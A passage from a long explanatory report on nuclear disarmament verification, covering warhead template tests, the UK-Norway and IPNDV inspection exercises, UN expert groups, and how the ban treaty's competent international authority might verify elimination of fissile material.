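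The Sandia panel did like letting the inspector choose at the last minute. Inspectors could use this method with many other instruments, and it makes cheating risky even if the host owns all the equipment.

### Tests since 2014

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (Philippe, Goldston and colleagues, 2016) describes the first laboratory trial, in which two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel sat under a hood with seven bubble detectors behind them. An object identical to the reference gave a flat result, as it should. The researchers easily detected three of the four fakes they tried: a mirror image of the pattern, a pattern with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The fourth, with one steel cube replaced by aluminium, was harder to detect. A genuine object would produce a result at least that unusual about once in 77 tests,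 so inspectors would probably want to repeat the measurement.

This demonstrated the principle well, but the objects contained no nuclear material, and the beam went through them from only one direction. Fast neutrons also don't distinguish isotopes very well. Other researchers have turned to slower neutrons, which each isotope absorbs strongly at particular energies. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) reports simulations in which such neutrons could be used to compare a hollow sphere of fissile material with a reference.

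Kowitt and colleagues have since tried slow neutrons on real uranium, using an information barrier with no digital parts. A neutron's energy determines how long it takes to reach the detector, so their circuit can select energies by counting only during two set intervals. One interval covers neutrons that uranium-235 absorbs strongly, and the other covers neutrons that neither uranium-235 nor uranium-238 absorbs strongly. The inspector sees only the two counts. A uranium sheet of undisclosed thickness is also in the beam, so the counts do not directly reveal what is in the inspected object.

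The ratio between the counts was 0.372 for a foil of highly enriched uranium and 0.482 for a plate of depleted uranium, which served as the fake. The difference is six times the measurement uncertainty. The circuit has about 500 components, all large enough to check individually, and the raw signal passes through only 15 of them.

The researchers had no plutonium and have not yet tested realistic warhead shapes. They also leave open how to check the detector, the power supply and the neutron source. For equipment supplied by the inspectors, they suggest making several copies and letting the host take apart all but two. With ten copies, their formula gives a 2 per cent chance that tampering goes undetected, but this is the chance that two particular copies are both left intact. If a single bugged copy were enough to steal a secret, the chance of it being left intact would be 20 per cent.

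Repeated measurements can also reveal a design that a single measurement would protect. Fichtlscherer and colleagues studied an X-ray technique that produces only one number for each position of the object. In a simulation, they took 1,030 such numbers, added 1 per cent noise, and reconstructed the layers of simple spheres. They assumed a symmetrical object with a known centre and left out the masking foil that the full method would use. The result suggests that a treaty should limit how many readings inspectors can take, though it does not show that the full method would reveal a design.

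### Norway plays the nuclear-armed state

All these instruments test an object already in front of them, but inspectors also have to follow it through a weapons plant where they are not allowed to look at most things. Britain and Norway began to practise this in 2007, after Britain told the 2005 review conference that it wanted to work with other governments on verification. According to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010), a nuclear-weapon state and a non-nuclear-weapon state had never before tried such research together. VERTIC took part as an independent observer.

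The UK and Norway started with verifying the dismantling of one warhead out of many, which they considered the "easiest" task, according to Hoibraten (2011). Inspectors would not have to work out whether the country had declared all its weapons.

The two teams invented a country called Torland, which had ten "Odin" bombs left and had invited inspectors from non-nuclear Luvania to watch it dismantle one. Norway played Torland and Britain played Luvania. Reversing their real roles reduced the risk that British secrets would leak and let each side see the problem from the other's position. The exercises took place in Norway, in a mock weapons laboratory whose layout the teams had put together from generic parts. A radioactive cobalt-60 source stood in for the bomb's plutonium core.

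The British inspectors made a preparatory visit in December 2008 and returned in June 2009 to monitor the dismantling. Torland used managed access, which means procedures for letting outsiders into a site without revealing its secrets. The hosts checked the inspectors' identities, took away their phones and watches, and searched them with a metal detector. Escorts went everywhere with them, and covers hid sensitive equipment. The inspectors could take notes only on numbered pads, which the hosts collected and read at the end of each visit. They could use their own computers in a room set aside for them outside the secure area.

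The inspectors' main job was to maintain the chain of custody over the bomb's core. Before the dismantling began, they swept the rooms with gamma and neutron detectors to check for other radioactive material, then sealed any place where something could get in or out. Cameras covered ceilings and unused exits. After each stage, the information barrier checked the container meant to hold the core, and ordinary radiation detectors confirmed that the other containers were empty. If only one radioactive source had gone in, and it was still in its container, the hosts could not have taken it out in another one.

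The hosts supplied the seals, so the inspectors needed a way to tell if somebody had replaced one. They coated each seal with glue containing glitter, which set in a random pattern that would be very hard to copy, and photographed it. Later they took a second photograph and switched quickly between the two so that any change would stand out.

Britain and Norway had designed the information barrier together, and each had built a working one. The inspectors used the barrier four times during the visit and got a green light each time. They reported high confidence that the declared objects had gone through the declared process, and Torland was satisfied that it had not given away any secrets.

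### Peeling seals and a missing first step

Both teams admitted "obvious weaknesses". Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the vehicles were almost impossible to seal properly. Applying and checking the seals took a great deal of time. The inspectors could not seal some of the covers because the hosts needed the tools beneath them for the dismantling, and those covers could also have hidden a shielded container. At times inspectors outnumbered hosts, and some inspectors could have taken measurements unsupervised. The hosts had supplied the equipment for the secure area, and nobody checked it for tampering during the exercise.

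Better glue, more staff and stricter procedures could fix much of this. The "initialization problem" was harder to solve, because none of the measurements could show that the object was an Odin bomb when the inspection began. The information barrier confirmed only that the object contained the declared radioactive material. The inspectors' other evidence consisted of serial numbers, dimensions and partly censored documents, all supplied by the hosts. The object could therefore have been a fake from the start, even if the inspectors had tracked it perfectly from the first room to the last.

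### Inspectors from Norway

In the 2009 exercise, the inspectors came from a country that already had nuclear weapons, so it was a better test of the procedures than of whether a non-nuclear country could carry out an inspection. The fairer test came in December 2010, when the teams took their real roles at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment. The building they used was unconnected with dismantling real British warheads, but the checkpoints and safety rules were realistic.

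*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), a paper by the two countries, reports that when Norwegian inspectors visited, their British hosts would not provide plans of the building or explain how the warhead container was made. The hosts described the building ambiguously, and the inspectors misunderstood what it was for. Explosives and fire regulations restricted the inspectors more than they had expected and made it harder for them to talk to one another. They could not identify how somebody might smuggle material out, or judge whether the seals and the radiation detector would work on the container. They left without a suitable plan for future inspections.

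Some of this was deliberate. The organisers had told the hosts to put security first and to respond to requests without volunteering help. The visit was also meant only to familiarise the inspectors with the site. But staff at a real weapons plant might well behave the same way, especially if its managers had not wanted inspectors. The two governments concluded that the parties should agree on detailed procedures well before anyone arrives, and that inspectors would probably need several visits. They also suggested re-examining why particular information was secret. A state could, for example, disclose some details of a building's security and then change the arrangements to compensate, but it cannot do that with a warhead design.

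The joint work on the barrier made steadier progress. The original version recognised only cobalt. By 2012 the teams had one that could check the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240, and they tried it on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay, a nuclear site in northern Scotland, with Euratom inspectors present. They improved the analysis and tested it again in 2014 on standard plutonium samples. They also wrote the software in two programming languages to see which version would be easier to check for tampering.

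The Norwegians had helped design a working plutonium detector without receiving any information that could help build a bomb. But the device worked only in a laboratory, and its makers called it a research tool. It did not measure the plutonium's mass, and nobody had tried it on a warhead.

The British and Norwegians also became interested in what inspectors mean when they say they are confident. Hosts and inspectors had grown friendlier during the 2009 exercise, which can help an inspection, but inspectors may mistake liking their hosts for having evidence. From 2013, the two countries and King's College London ran exercises with students from several countries, including Egypt, Russia and South Africa, to study how such judgements form. They had held six by April 2015.

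### The Quad

The United States and Sweden later joined Britain and Norway in the Quad Nuclear Verification Partnership, which has two members with nuclear weapons and two without. Its first joint project was a role-playing exercise called LETTERPRESS, according to *Highlights of the Quad Multilateral Nuclear Arms Control Research Initiative LETTERPRESS Simulation* (2019). The four countries held it in 2017 at RAF Honington, an air base in eastern England that once housed British nuclear bombs. ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA Touts Role in Multilateral Nonproliferation Program* (2017) describes the exercise as one of many planned over several years.

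The participation of four countries made the exercise more like an international inspection, where people from different governments have to agree on what they have seen. But the four countries were on friendly terms, and all of them wanted the exercise to work. A team that included Russians, Chinese and Americans would have much more trouble agreeing on who could bring equipment into a warhead store, or on whether a suspicious reading came from an equipment fault or from cheating.

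The United States and Britain had also practised verification without non-nuclear partners. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes an exercise in 2010 and 2011 that ended with a visit to verify the dismantling of a fictional country's warhead. Article I is much less of an obstacle between two nuclear-weapon states, but the two sides still had to negotiate which instruments they could use and how.

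### What a non-nuclear state can contribute

The British-Norwegian work is good evidence against the claim that Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty rule out inspectors from non-nuclear states. Norwegian specialists helped to design the instruments and procedures and entered a British weapons site, and neither government thought that this broke the treaty. The two governments concluded in 2010 that non-nuclear states could feasibly help to maintain the chain of custody. Their involvement also makes the result more credible to other countries, which have little reason to trust two nuclear-armed states that say they have checked each other.

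The two governments were much less sure about authentication, and said in 2010 that the role of non-nuclear states in it was unclear. A template test might eventually let a Norwegian inspector confirm that an object matches a reference warhead. Someone would still have to establish that the reference warhead was real, and picking it at random from a deployed missile requires access that only a nuclear-armed state can grant.

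None of these exercises involved a real warhead, and no international body was responsible for using the results. Governments could begin verification with an imperfect test, because inspectors could combine it with records, seals and random selection, and require more certainty as arsenals shrank. But first a nuclear-armed state would have to offer a real warhead for inspection. Kowitt and colleagues write that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of nuclear weapons under an arms control agreement with another state.

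## The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification

In December 2014, as the British-Norwegian work neared its end, the US State Department announced a similar but much larger project. The International Partnership for Nuclear Disarmament Verification (IPNDV) brings together officials and scientists from countries with and without nuclear weapons to work out how inspectors could follow a warhead to its destruction. It is not based on a treaty, has no inspectors, and cannot oblige its members to do anything. Argentina, which joined in May 2016, called it an "informal partnership" in *Nuclear disarmament verification* (2017), the UN Secretary-General's collection of governments' views.

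### How the Partnership began

The idea for the partnership came from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit founded by the media owner Ted Turner and the former senator Sam Nunn. NTI ran a pilot project on verification with three US government departments and the governments of Norway, Sweden and Britain. More than 40 experts took part. In July 2014 NTI published four reports, which recommended above all that countries work together to identify and address the gaps in verification.

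Corey Hinderstein led the pilot project and later became a senior official at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American warheads. Hinderstein (2024) recalls in *Acting Principal Deputy Administrator Corey Hinderstein Remarks at the International Partnership* that the UK-Norway Initiative was a main reason for giving non-nuclear states a large role. At the launch, NTI argued that only a handful of countries, chiefly the United States and Russia, had deep experience of verification, so other countries could contribute little to checking an arms control agreement.

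The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation pointed out that the announcement came days before a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons. The conference was the third in a series that helped lead to the ban treaty, and the United States had stayed away from the first two. The timing is weak evidence that Washington wanted something constructive to show in Vienna, since NTI had published its recommendation five months earlier after several years of work.

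Officials from more than 25 countries attended the first meeting in Washington in March 2015, and NTI's *More than 25 States Attend Inaugural Meeting of International Partnership* reports that 23 of those countries were non-nuclear-weapon states. NTI and the State Department led the Partnership together, and NTI also served as its secretariat, with some funding from Canada. Members' own experts lead the small groups that do much of the work. Australia and Poland, for example, co-chaired the on-site inspections group. Hinderstein says the Partnership's informality lets officials talk frankly, without prepared statements.

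### Fourteen steps

The Partnership spent its first phase, which ended in 2017, on how inspectors could monitor the dismantling of a single warhead. It divided the process into 14 steps, from the missile to the disposal of the warhead's material. Grouped into five stages, they run roughly like this:

| Stage | What the owner does | What inspectors could check |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment site | Takes the warhead off its missile or aircraft and stores it | The item matches the owner's declaration; its container has a seal |
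| Transport and storage | Moves the warhead to a depot and later to a dismantlement plant | Seals and identifying marks are intact |
| Dismantlement plant | Separates the fissile material from the explosives and other parts | Which containers hold fissile material or explosives before and after, and that nothing else leaves the area |
| Storage of parts | Keeps the parts in monitored stores | Seals and records still agree |
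| Disposal | Destroys the explosives and processes the fissile material until it is no longer secret | The material does not return to weapons |

Inspectors have a role at every stage, but they have to wait outside during the dismantling itself because anyone in the room would see the warhead's design, so they rely on checks before and after. A warhead contains chemical explosives around fissile material. If one sealed container afterwards holds plutonium but no explosive, and another holds explosive but no plutonium, neither can contain an intact weapon.

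Dividing the process into steps makes the problem more manageable. In its second phase, from 2018, the Partnership could consider which instruments and procedures would suit each step. But a government that wanted to cheat would choose the weakest step. If inspectors had a 95 per cent chance of noticing a swap at 13 of the 14 steps and a 50 per cent chance at the other, the whole system would be only 50 per cent reliable against a host who knew which step was weakest.

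The 14 steps also begin with a warhead that its owner has already declared, so they do not help find undeclared ones. The Partnership addressed declarations of whole arsenals in its second phase.

At the end of the first phase, the members concluded that existing technologies, information barriers and inspection procedures "should make possible multilaterally monitored nuclear warhead dismantlement", although "tough challenges" remained. An account published around 2020 by the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, calls this the Partnership's "Key Judgment". The conclusion matters because the members included nuclear-weapon states, which have the most to lose if an inspection reveals secrets. But it concerns what should be possible under some future agreement, and it did not commit any member to open a warhead plant to inspectors.

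### NuDiVe and the Belgian measurements

The second phase included five exercises and technology demonstrations, which the members described as a move from "paper to practice". They practised keeping track of mock warhead material, detecting explosives, and checking that explosives and fissile material had been in separate containers since dismantlement.

Germany and France led the best-known exercise, Nuclear Disarmament Verification (NuDiVe), in 2019 at Jülich, a research centre in western Germany. A second followed there in 2022. Participants from several countries practised checking that nobody diverted material while technicians took apart a simulated warhead. British inspectors had faced much the same task in Norway in 2009, but the NuDiVe team was multinational.

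The Belgian Nuclear Research Centre hosted a ten-day demonstration of ways to detect the presence or absence of nuclear material. Proving absence can be harder than proving presence, because a container that gives no reading may be empty or may have shielding thick enough to hide what is inside. Inspectors would need to test for absence often, because most containers leaving a dismantlement plant should hold no fissile material, and any of them could be used to smuggle some out.

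According to the European Leadership Network's account, which was written by a member of the Partnership, the exercises showed that states with and without nuclear weapons can plan and carry out such work together without breaching safety, security or non-proliferation rules. That is useful because governments had long cited those rules as an obstacle. The exercises provide much less evidence of how often inspectors would catch a determined cheat. To measure that, hosts would have to try to cheat repeatedly. Even if inspectors caught three attempts out of three, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 37 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

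### Who comes to the meetings

By 2024 experts from 30 countries had produced more than 60 papers, Hinderstein said. Fewer countries turn up in practice. NTI's reports on the meetings give these figures:

| Meeting | Participants | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| London, December 2018 | More than 100 | 24, and the EU |
| Brussels, June 2022 | More than 50 | 19 |
| Sydney, December 2022 | More than 60 | 18 |
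| Geneva, June 2024 (tenth anniversary) | More than 100 | 20 |

The pandemic kept the members from meeting in person for more than two years, which probably explains part of the drop. In Sydney, they refined a work plan for the next two to three years, according to NTI's *The IPNDV Gathers in Sydney for 2022 Plenary Meeting*.

The United States, Britain and France have all taken part. Russia and China sent observers in the early years but did not become full partners. Their absence is a serious gap, since they hold about half of the world's warheads. Methods that suit the United States and its allies may not satisfy Russian security officials. The Trilateral Initiative was much smaller, but Russian laboratories helped build its equipment.

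It is unclear whether Washington still leads and funds the Partnership as it did in 2024. Hinderstein said that June that the National Nuclear Security Administration looked forward to "sustaining and even growing" its involvement, but the Biden administration left office seven months later. DiNanno (2026), the under secretary of state responsible for arms control, told the Senate in March 2026 that a reorganisation had made the State Department "leaner and more efficient". That could mean less money for the Partnership, but it is not evidence of a cut. In April, Mayhew and colleagues, including Michael Edinger, who had worked on the Partnership at the State Department, urged governments to support it.

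An informal partnership is vulnerable to this kind of uncertainty because a government can stop sending experts or paying for meetings without withdrawing from a treaty or explaining itself.

### The United Nations groups

The United Nations has its own, slower process, which includes the countries missing from IPNDV. In 2016 the General Assembly asked for a group of governmental experts to consider how verification could advance nuclear disarmament. The group met in 2018 and 2019 and agreed on a report. The Assembly then requested a second group of up to 25 experts, which met for a total of four weeks in 2022 and 2023.

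Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had experts in the second group: the five nuclear-weapon states, India and Pakistan. These seven states own about 99 per cent of the world's warheads. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, during the group's first week of meetings, but the experts still adopted their report unanimously on 19 May 2023.

The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts to further consider nuclear disarmament verification issues* (2023) defines disarmament verification as a process "driven by states parties to a specific treaty, agreement or arrangement", in which they gather and analyse information to assess compliance. That definition gives the parties control and guarantees outsiders nothing. The text also records the experts' disagreements. Some cited a 1978 UN declaration that disarmament affects the vital security interests of all states to argue that every country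 should be able to take part. Others cited UN principles of 1988, which give the parties to an agreement equal rights in verification.

The experts also disagreed about what inspectors should inspect. Some wanted to concentrate on fissile material and the plants that handle it, and several considered IAEA safeguards a good model. Others thought safeguards did not apply. Another group wanted to cover the whole life of a weapon, including the dismantling of the warhead and its non-nuclear parts. They disagreed about missiles too. Some saw no need to verify the elimination of missiles, because missiles would have no warheads to carry if all nuclear material were under safeguards. But a country that kept its missiles could rearm faster, which is a good reason to include them when arsenals approach zero.

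The group discussed setting up a body of scientists and engineers to work on such questions, but in its conclusions it only "recognized" the work already done on the idea. *Addressing "Vienna issues"* (2024), a paper by the Vienna Group of Ten (eleven mostly European countries, despite the name), was more enthusiastic and called the report a "solid conceptual basis" for practical work. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 164 to 1, with one abstention, to ask all members for their views on creating the body (*Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, 2024).

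A year later UN members went ahead, voting 170 to 2, with two abstentions, to establish a 21-member Group of Scientific and Technical Experts. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reproduces the resolution and gives the vote. The Secretary-General selects the members from government nominees for their technical expertise, and they serve in a personal capacity. They are to hold four two-week sessions in Geneva and Vienna between January 2027 and September 2029. Their agenda largely matches IPNDV's 14 steps, from declarations to the safeguarding of material, but adds delivery vehicles and how to confirm that a state has declared everything.

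The earlier groups worked by consensus, so any expert could block a finding. The new group should also seek consensus, but if its members cannot agree, each expert may add their own view to the report. This makes it harder for one country to weaken a technical conclusion, although governments may find a divided report easier to ignore.

The new group has a much narrower role than an inspectorate. It will meet for eight weeks in total to study methods and preserve knowledge, and its instructions don't mention experiments or inspections. It is temporary, though the General Assembly could extend it after receiving its report in 2029. UN work also continues outside the group. According to UNIDIR's *Exploring verification pathways* (2026), a separate expert panel will present six policy memos in Geneva on 10 December 2026.

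### Preparation or substitute

Supporters of all this work argue that verification takes so long to develop that governments must start before they have a treaty. If the United States and Russia agreed next year to dismantle 1,000 warheads each, negotiators would need instruments that both sides had already examined and inspectors who had already practised. Hinderstein adds that a pause in arms control is a good time for this work because nobody is fixated on the details of the next treaty. Good methods might also make leaders more willing to negotiate, since they would know they could detect cheating.

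The IAEA's shortage of weapons experts in South Africa and the Trilateral Initiative's unsolved authentication problem both support this argument.

Critics worry that governments can use technical work as a substitute for disarmament. A government that is modernising its arsenal can sponsor a workshop on dismantling warheads and report this as progress under Article VI. The 2010 action plan makes this easier because it includes cooperation on verification in what states should support. The European Leadership Network's account concludes that the Partnership "is demonstrating meaningful progress towards a world without nuclear weapons", though the Partnership's work had not removed any warheads.

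A related fear is that nuclear-armed states will refuse to disarm until the methods are perfect. Brazil took part in IPNDV and valued its technical work, but warned in its 2017 submission to the UN that technical arrangements should not become an obstacle to political goals. The second UN group addressed this by agreeing that verification work is "not an end in itself" and "not a prerequisite to progress on nuclear disarmament". Other countries can quote this wording if a nuclear-armed state uses unfinished research as an excuse for not disarming, but it does not stop the state from doing so.

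Some of the UN experts, whom the report does not name, objected for almost the opposite reason. They thought that looking for gaps in verification made sense only once a treaty had settled what to verify, and that training people before then had "no practical value". They have a point. Hinderstein's own speech raises the question of whether future agreements will limit numbers or capabilities, and delivery systems or warheads, and each answer calls for different inspections. But "no practical value" is an overstatement, because almost any agreement to dismantle warheads would need reliable seals, a way to detect plutonium without revealing a design, and people who know how to use both.

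The substitution argument is harder to test, because nobody can observe what governments would have done without the Partnership. There is little sign that its members would otherwise have disarmed faster. New START expired because of a political breakdown, even though the United States and Russia had well-tested methods for verifying it. This also weakens the case made by the Partnership's more optimistic supporters, since those methods did not save the treaty.

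Supporters often point to the seismologists who helped prepare the nuclear test ban. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva, on a Swedish proposal, set up a Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could pool their seismic records to detect underground explosions. The group designed a worldwide system for exchanging data, held large trials in 1984 and 1991, and began a third in 1995. Negotiations on a comprehensive ban began in Geneva in 1994 and took less than three years. The treaty's monitoring network grew out of the third trial.

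Verification had been a point of dispute before then. In 1982 the Reagan administration declined to resume talks on a test ban, partly on the grounds that nobody could verify one adequately. Two decades of shared data made that argument harder to sustain. But the experts had worked for 18 years by the time negotiations began, and by then the Cold War had ended and Washington and Moscow had stopped testing. The preparation probably helped governments finish the treaty quickly but did little to persuade them to seek one.

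IPNDV also lacks some advantages that the seismic group had. American and Soviet scientists both took part in the seismic group, whereas Russia is outside the Partnership. The new UN group may come closer to the seismic group's membership, depending on whom the Secretary-General selects, but it has no instructions to run trials. The seismologists could also practise every day on earthquakes, which register on the same instruments as explosions and which no government can keep secret. IPNDV's members will have nothing comparable to practise on until a nuclear-armed state lets them near a warhead.

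## The ban treaty's competent international authority

The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, usually called the ban treaty, requires its parties to choose a body to verify disarmament, something IPNDV cannot do. A UN conference adopted the treaty on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one, and it entered into force in January 2021. Its parties may not develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory. Article 4 sets out how a state with nuclear weapons would give them up under the supervision of a "competent international authority". The treaty does not name this authority, which would have no disarmament to supervise because no nuclear-armed state has joined.

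### Three ways to join

Within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, a new party must tell the UN Secretary-General whether it has nuclear weapons, used to have them, or has another country's weapons on its territory. The answer determines which part of Article 4 applies. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies reproduces the full text, which covers three situations:

| Position on joining | What the state must do | The authority's role |
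|---|---|---|
| Had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017 but has already eliminated them | Cooperate in verifying that its programme is gone | Verify, and report to the parties |
| Still has nuclear weapons | Take them out of service at once and destroy them under a binding plan | Negotiate the plan and verify the elimination |
| Hosts another state's nuclear weapons | Have them removed promptly and declare that they are gone | None |

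Diplomats call the first route "eliminate then join" and the second "join then eliminate". The first applies only to states that had nuclear weapons after the day the conference adopted the treaty, so South Africa, which dismantled its bombs decades earlier, could join as an ordinary non-nuclear state.

The second route is more complicated. Suppose Britain ratified the treaty on 1 January 2027. The treaty would take effect for Britain 90 days later, on 1 April, and Britain would immediately have to take its warheads off its submarines. By the end of May it would have to submit a plan with deadlines for eliminating its weapons and either eliminating or irreversibly converting every facility connected with them. The authority would negotiate this plan with Britain and send it to the next meeting of the parties for approval. The next regular meeting would be in November 2028, so Britain could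 wait 18 months to learn whether the other parties accepted its plan.

Article 4 does not specify what would happen if they rejected it. It also does not exclude Britain, which would by then be a party, from taking part in the decision.

A state taking either of the first two routes must also conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA that covers both declared and undeclared material. Most other parties only have to keep the safeguards they already had. But a state that joins while it still has nuclear weapons need not start negotiating the agreement until it has carried out its plan, and then has 18 months to bring it into force. For up to 18 months after the last warhead was gone, inspectors might therefore lack the full safeguards meant to show that nobody is making new ones. The authority could cover this period if the plan gave it the right to stay.

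The third route is for countries such as Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey, where independent researchers believe the United States keeps about 100 bombs. None of them has joined the treaty. Paragraph 6 of Article 4 assigns the authority to verify elimination under the first three paragraphs, but the rule on hosted weapons is in the fourth. A host country therefore only has to provide its own declaration as proof. This seems a strange omission, because an inspector could fairly easily check that a storage vault is empty.

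### Why the drafters named nobody

Paragraph 6 says that the parties "shall designate" one or more authorities "to negotiate and verify" the elimination of weapons programmes. It sets no date. If a state with nuclear weapons, or one that recently had them, joins before the parties have designated anyone, the UN Secretary-General must call an extraordinary meeting to take whatever decisions are needed.

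The first draft of the treaty, in May 2017, gave the IAEA the job of checking the nuclear inventories of states that had already disarmed, and left arrangements for states that still had weapons to later protocols. Many delegations wanted states to be able to join before they had finished disarming. The final text allowed this, and transferred the IAEA's role in verifying that a programme was gone to an authority to be chosen later.

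The negotiators had about four weeks in total, and none of the nuclear-armed states took part. They would have had to design inspections of warhead plants without anyone who ran one. They also could not know which state would disarm first, and North Korea's 60 or so warheads would need a much smaller inspectorate than the 5,000 in the United States.

Brazil and Mexico's *Designation of a Competent International Authority/Authorities* (2022), a paper for the parties' first meeting, presents the lack of detail as "a virtue" because it leaves later meetings free to decide how the system should work. It notes that paragraph 6 has the parties "designate" an authority rather than "establish" one, which would have meant creating it, so they can choose an existing agency, a new one, or some mixture of the two. They can also split the work, with one body negotiating the plan and another sending the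 inspectors.

The two governments wanted the parties to decide first what kind of verification they needed, then how far the authority's mandate should extend, and only then how it should be structured. This is a sensible order for designing an institution, but it leaves the choice of one until last. They also pointed out that the treaty did not require the parties to designate an authority until a state that has or once had nuclear weapons was about to join. On this reading, 75 parties can comply with paragraph 6 indefinitely without designating one, as long as no nuclear-armed state is interested in joining.

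### Ten years and ninety days

Article 4 required the first meeting of the parties, held in Vienna in June 2022, to set two deadlines. The parties gave a state that joins with nuclear weapons ten years to destroy them, with a possible extension of up to five years. A state that hosts another country's weapons has 90 days to have them removed.

Britain could easily meet a ten-year deadline, which would require dismantling about 23 warheads a year. The United States would have to dismantle about 500 a year. It dismantled 184 in 2020, and at that pace it would need 27 years. Meeting the deadline is still physically possible, since the United States dismantled more than 1,000 warheads a year in the early 1990s, but it did so without foreign inspectors checking every container. Stopping for measurements and seals would slow the work.

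The Vienna meeting also set up an informal working group on Article 4. Mexico and New Zealand led it at first, and Malaysia later replaced Mexico. NTI's *Risky Business* notes that the meeting's action plan called for cooperation with the IAEA and the test-ban organisation, especially on safeguards and verification. None of this committed the parties to a particular candidate for the authority.

### The candidates

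At the parties' third meeting, in March 2025, Austria argued for involving the IAEA more closely. Its delegate said the agency's work in South Africa was directly relevant to states that disarm before they join the treaty (United Nations, 2025). Brazil and Mexico suggest that the parties could make a request under the agency's statute.

The treaty's parties cannot oblige the IAEA to agree, however. The agency's board would have to approve, and the five nuclear-weapon states, which all reject the ban treaty, normally sit on the board and pay a large part of the agency's budget. Brazil and Mexico warn about this indirectly, advising the parties not to be constrained by the "hierarchies" between nuclear-weapon states and others in existing institutions. The IAEA has also never negotiated a disarmament plan. It regularly negotiates safeguards agreements, but those follow a standard model, and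 a government's timetable for scrapping its nuclear weapons would not.

A new body would not be subject to the board. Shea's proposed International Nuclear Disarmament Agency is the most developed design for one, and a version set up under the ban treaty could answer to the treaty's own parties. But those parties are mostly small or developing countries, and until a nuclear-armed state joined, they would be paying for an agency with no one to inspect. If they waited for such a state to join before setting up the agency, they would have to recruit and train its staff after the ten-year countdown had begun.

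*Fit for Purpose* (Patton, Philippe and Mian, 2019) recommends an "evolutionary strategy" that tries to avoid both problems. The parties would begin with modest institutions, such as scientific advisers, and add to them as the treaty's needs grew. Brazil and Mexico cite the proposal in support of their own step-by-step approach. The parties have partly followed it, creating a Scientific Advisory Group at their first meeting and consulting it on verification since. The strategy's weakness is that each stage needs a reason to begin. The need for inspectors will become obvious only when a nuclear-armed government decides to join, and that government might have just a few years in office to carry out its decision.

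Austria has also proposed that the parties designate the test-ban organisation, CTBTO, for the narrower job of verifying the ban treaty's prohibition on testing. It told the 2025 meeting that this could be a "key deliverable" for the treaty's first review conference. The idea is cheap and practical, because the organisation's sensor network already exists and would hardly need to change. But Article 1 contains the testing ban, and designating the CTBTO would not fill the gap in Article 4, whose authority is supposed to verify that a weapons programme no longer exists. The CTBTO's members would also have to agree, and they include the United States, Russia and China.

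Whichever body is chosen, Article 9 of the treaty says that the costs of verification and destruction "should be borne" by the disarming state. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. Article 9 would spare the IAEA's other members the cost of inspecting warheads if the agency were chosen. But "should" is weaker than the "shall" that the treaty uses for the costs of meetings, and a poor country such as North Korea would probably need help paying.

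### Locking up the material

The choice of authority depends partly on what it would have to do. At the 2025 meeting the working group's co-chair from New Zealand presented a method, developed by experts at UNIDIR and Princeton University, that would keep inspectors away from warhead secrets altogether. It tracks fissile material and ignores the warheads. It would work roughly like this:

1. The disarming state declares how much plutonium and highly enriched uranium it has in total.
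2. It moves all of this material, including the material inside its warheads, into a closed sector. The IAEA monitors what goes in and out but does not look inside the containers.
3. The state opens the rest of its nuclear weapons complex. Inspectors go through this open sector and confirm that it contains no warheads or fissile material.
4. Inside the closed sector, the state's own technicians dismantle the warheads on the schedule in the agreed plan. They blend or otherwise process the material until its form is no longer secret.
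5. The authority's inspectors measure the material as it comes out for disposal and keep a running total.
6. When the closed sector is empty, the inspectors compare their total with the original declaration. If the two agree, the balance closes.

The method avoids the initialization problem from the exercise in Norway because it does not depend on any one object being a real warhead. If the state put a dummy into the closed sector and kept the real warhead somewhere else, the real warhead's plutonium would never come out, and the final total would be too low. Inspectors do not need an information barrier or a trusted reference warhead, because they never measure a warhead.

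The method works only for a state that is giving up all its warheads. A country cutting its arsenal from 5,000 warheads to 1,000 would always have some left in its closed sector, so inspectors could never empty it and check the total. This is probably why American and Russian negotiators, whose countries both meant to keep nuclear arsenals, had little use for it.

It also postpones most of the assurance until the end. For up to ten years, the other parties would know that the state had locked its material away, but not how many working warheads were stored with it. Under Article 17, a party can withdraw from the ban treaty on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. A state that changed its mind in the third year could leave with most of its arsenal intact. Inspectors would see the containers leave the closed sector, so other countries would have warning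 but no means of stopping it. A plan could reduce the risk by requiring the state to wreck a component of every warhead early on and process the material afterwards.

### One per cent of ten tonnes

A state could hide enough plutonium for several bombs within the measurement error of the final comparison. Suppose it declares 10 tonnes of plutonium, and by the end the inspectors have measured 9.9 tonnes coming out. If their measurements are only accurate to 1 per cent, the missing 100 kilograms could be measurement error or a real shortfall. At the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms per bomb, 100 kilograms is enough for 12 bombs, twice as many as South Africa built.

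If the inspectors measured 10 tonnes to within 0.08 per cent, the error would still be 8 kilograms. To have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a loss of that size, with no more than a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they would need a standard error about 3.3 times smaller, which is 2.4 kilograms, or 0.024 per cent.

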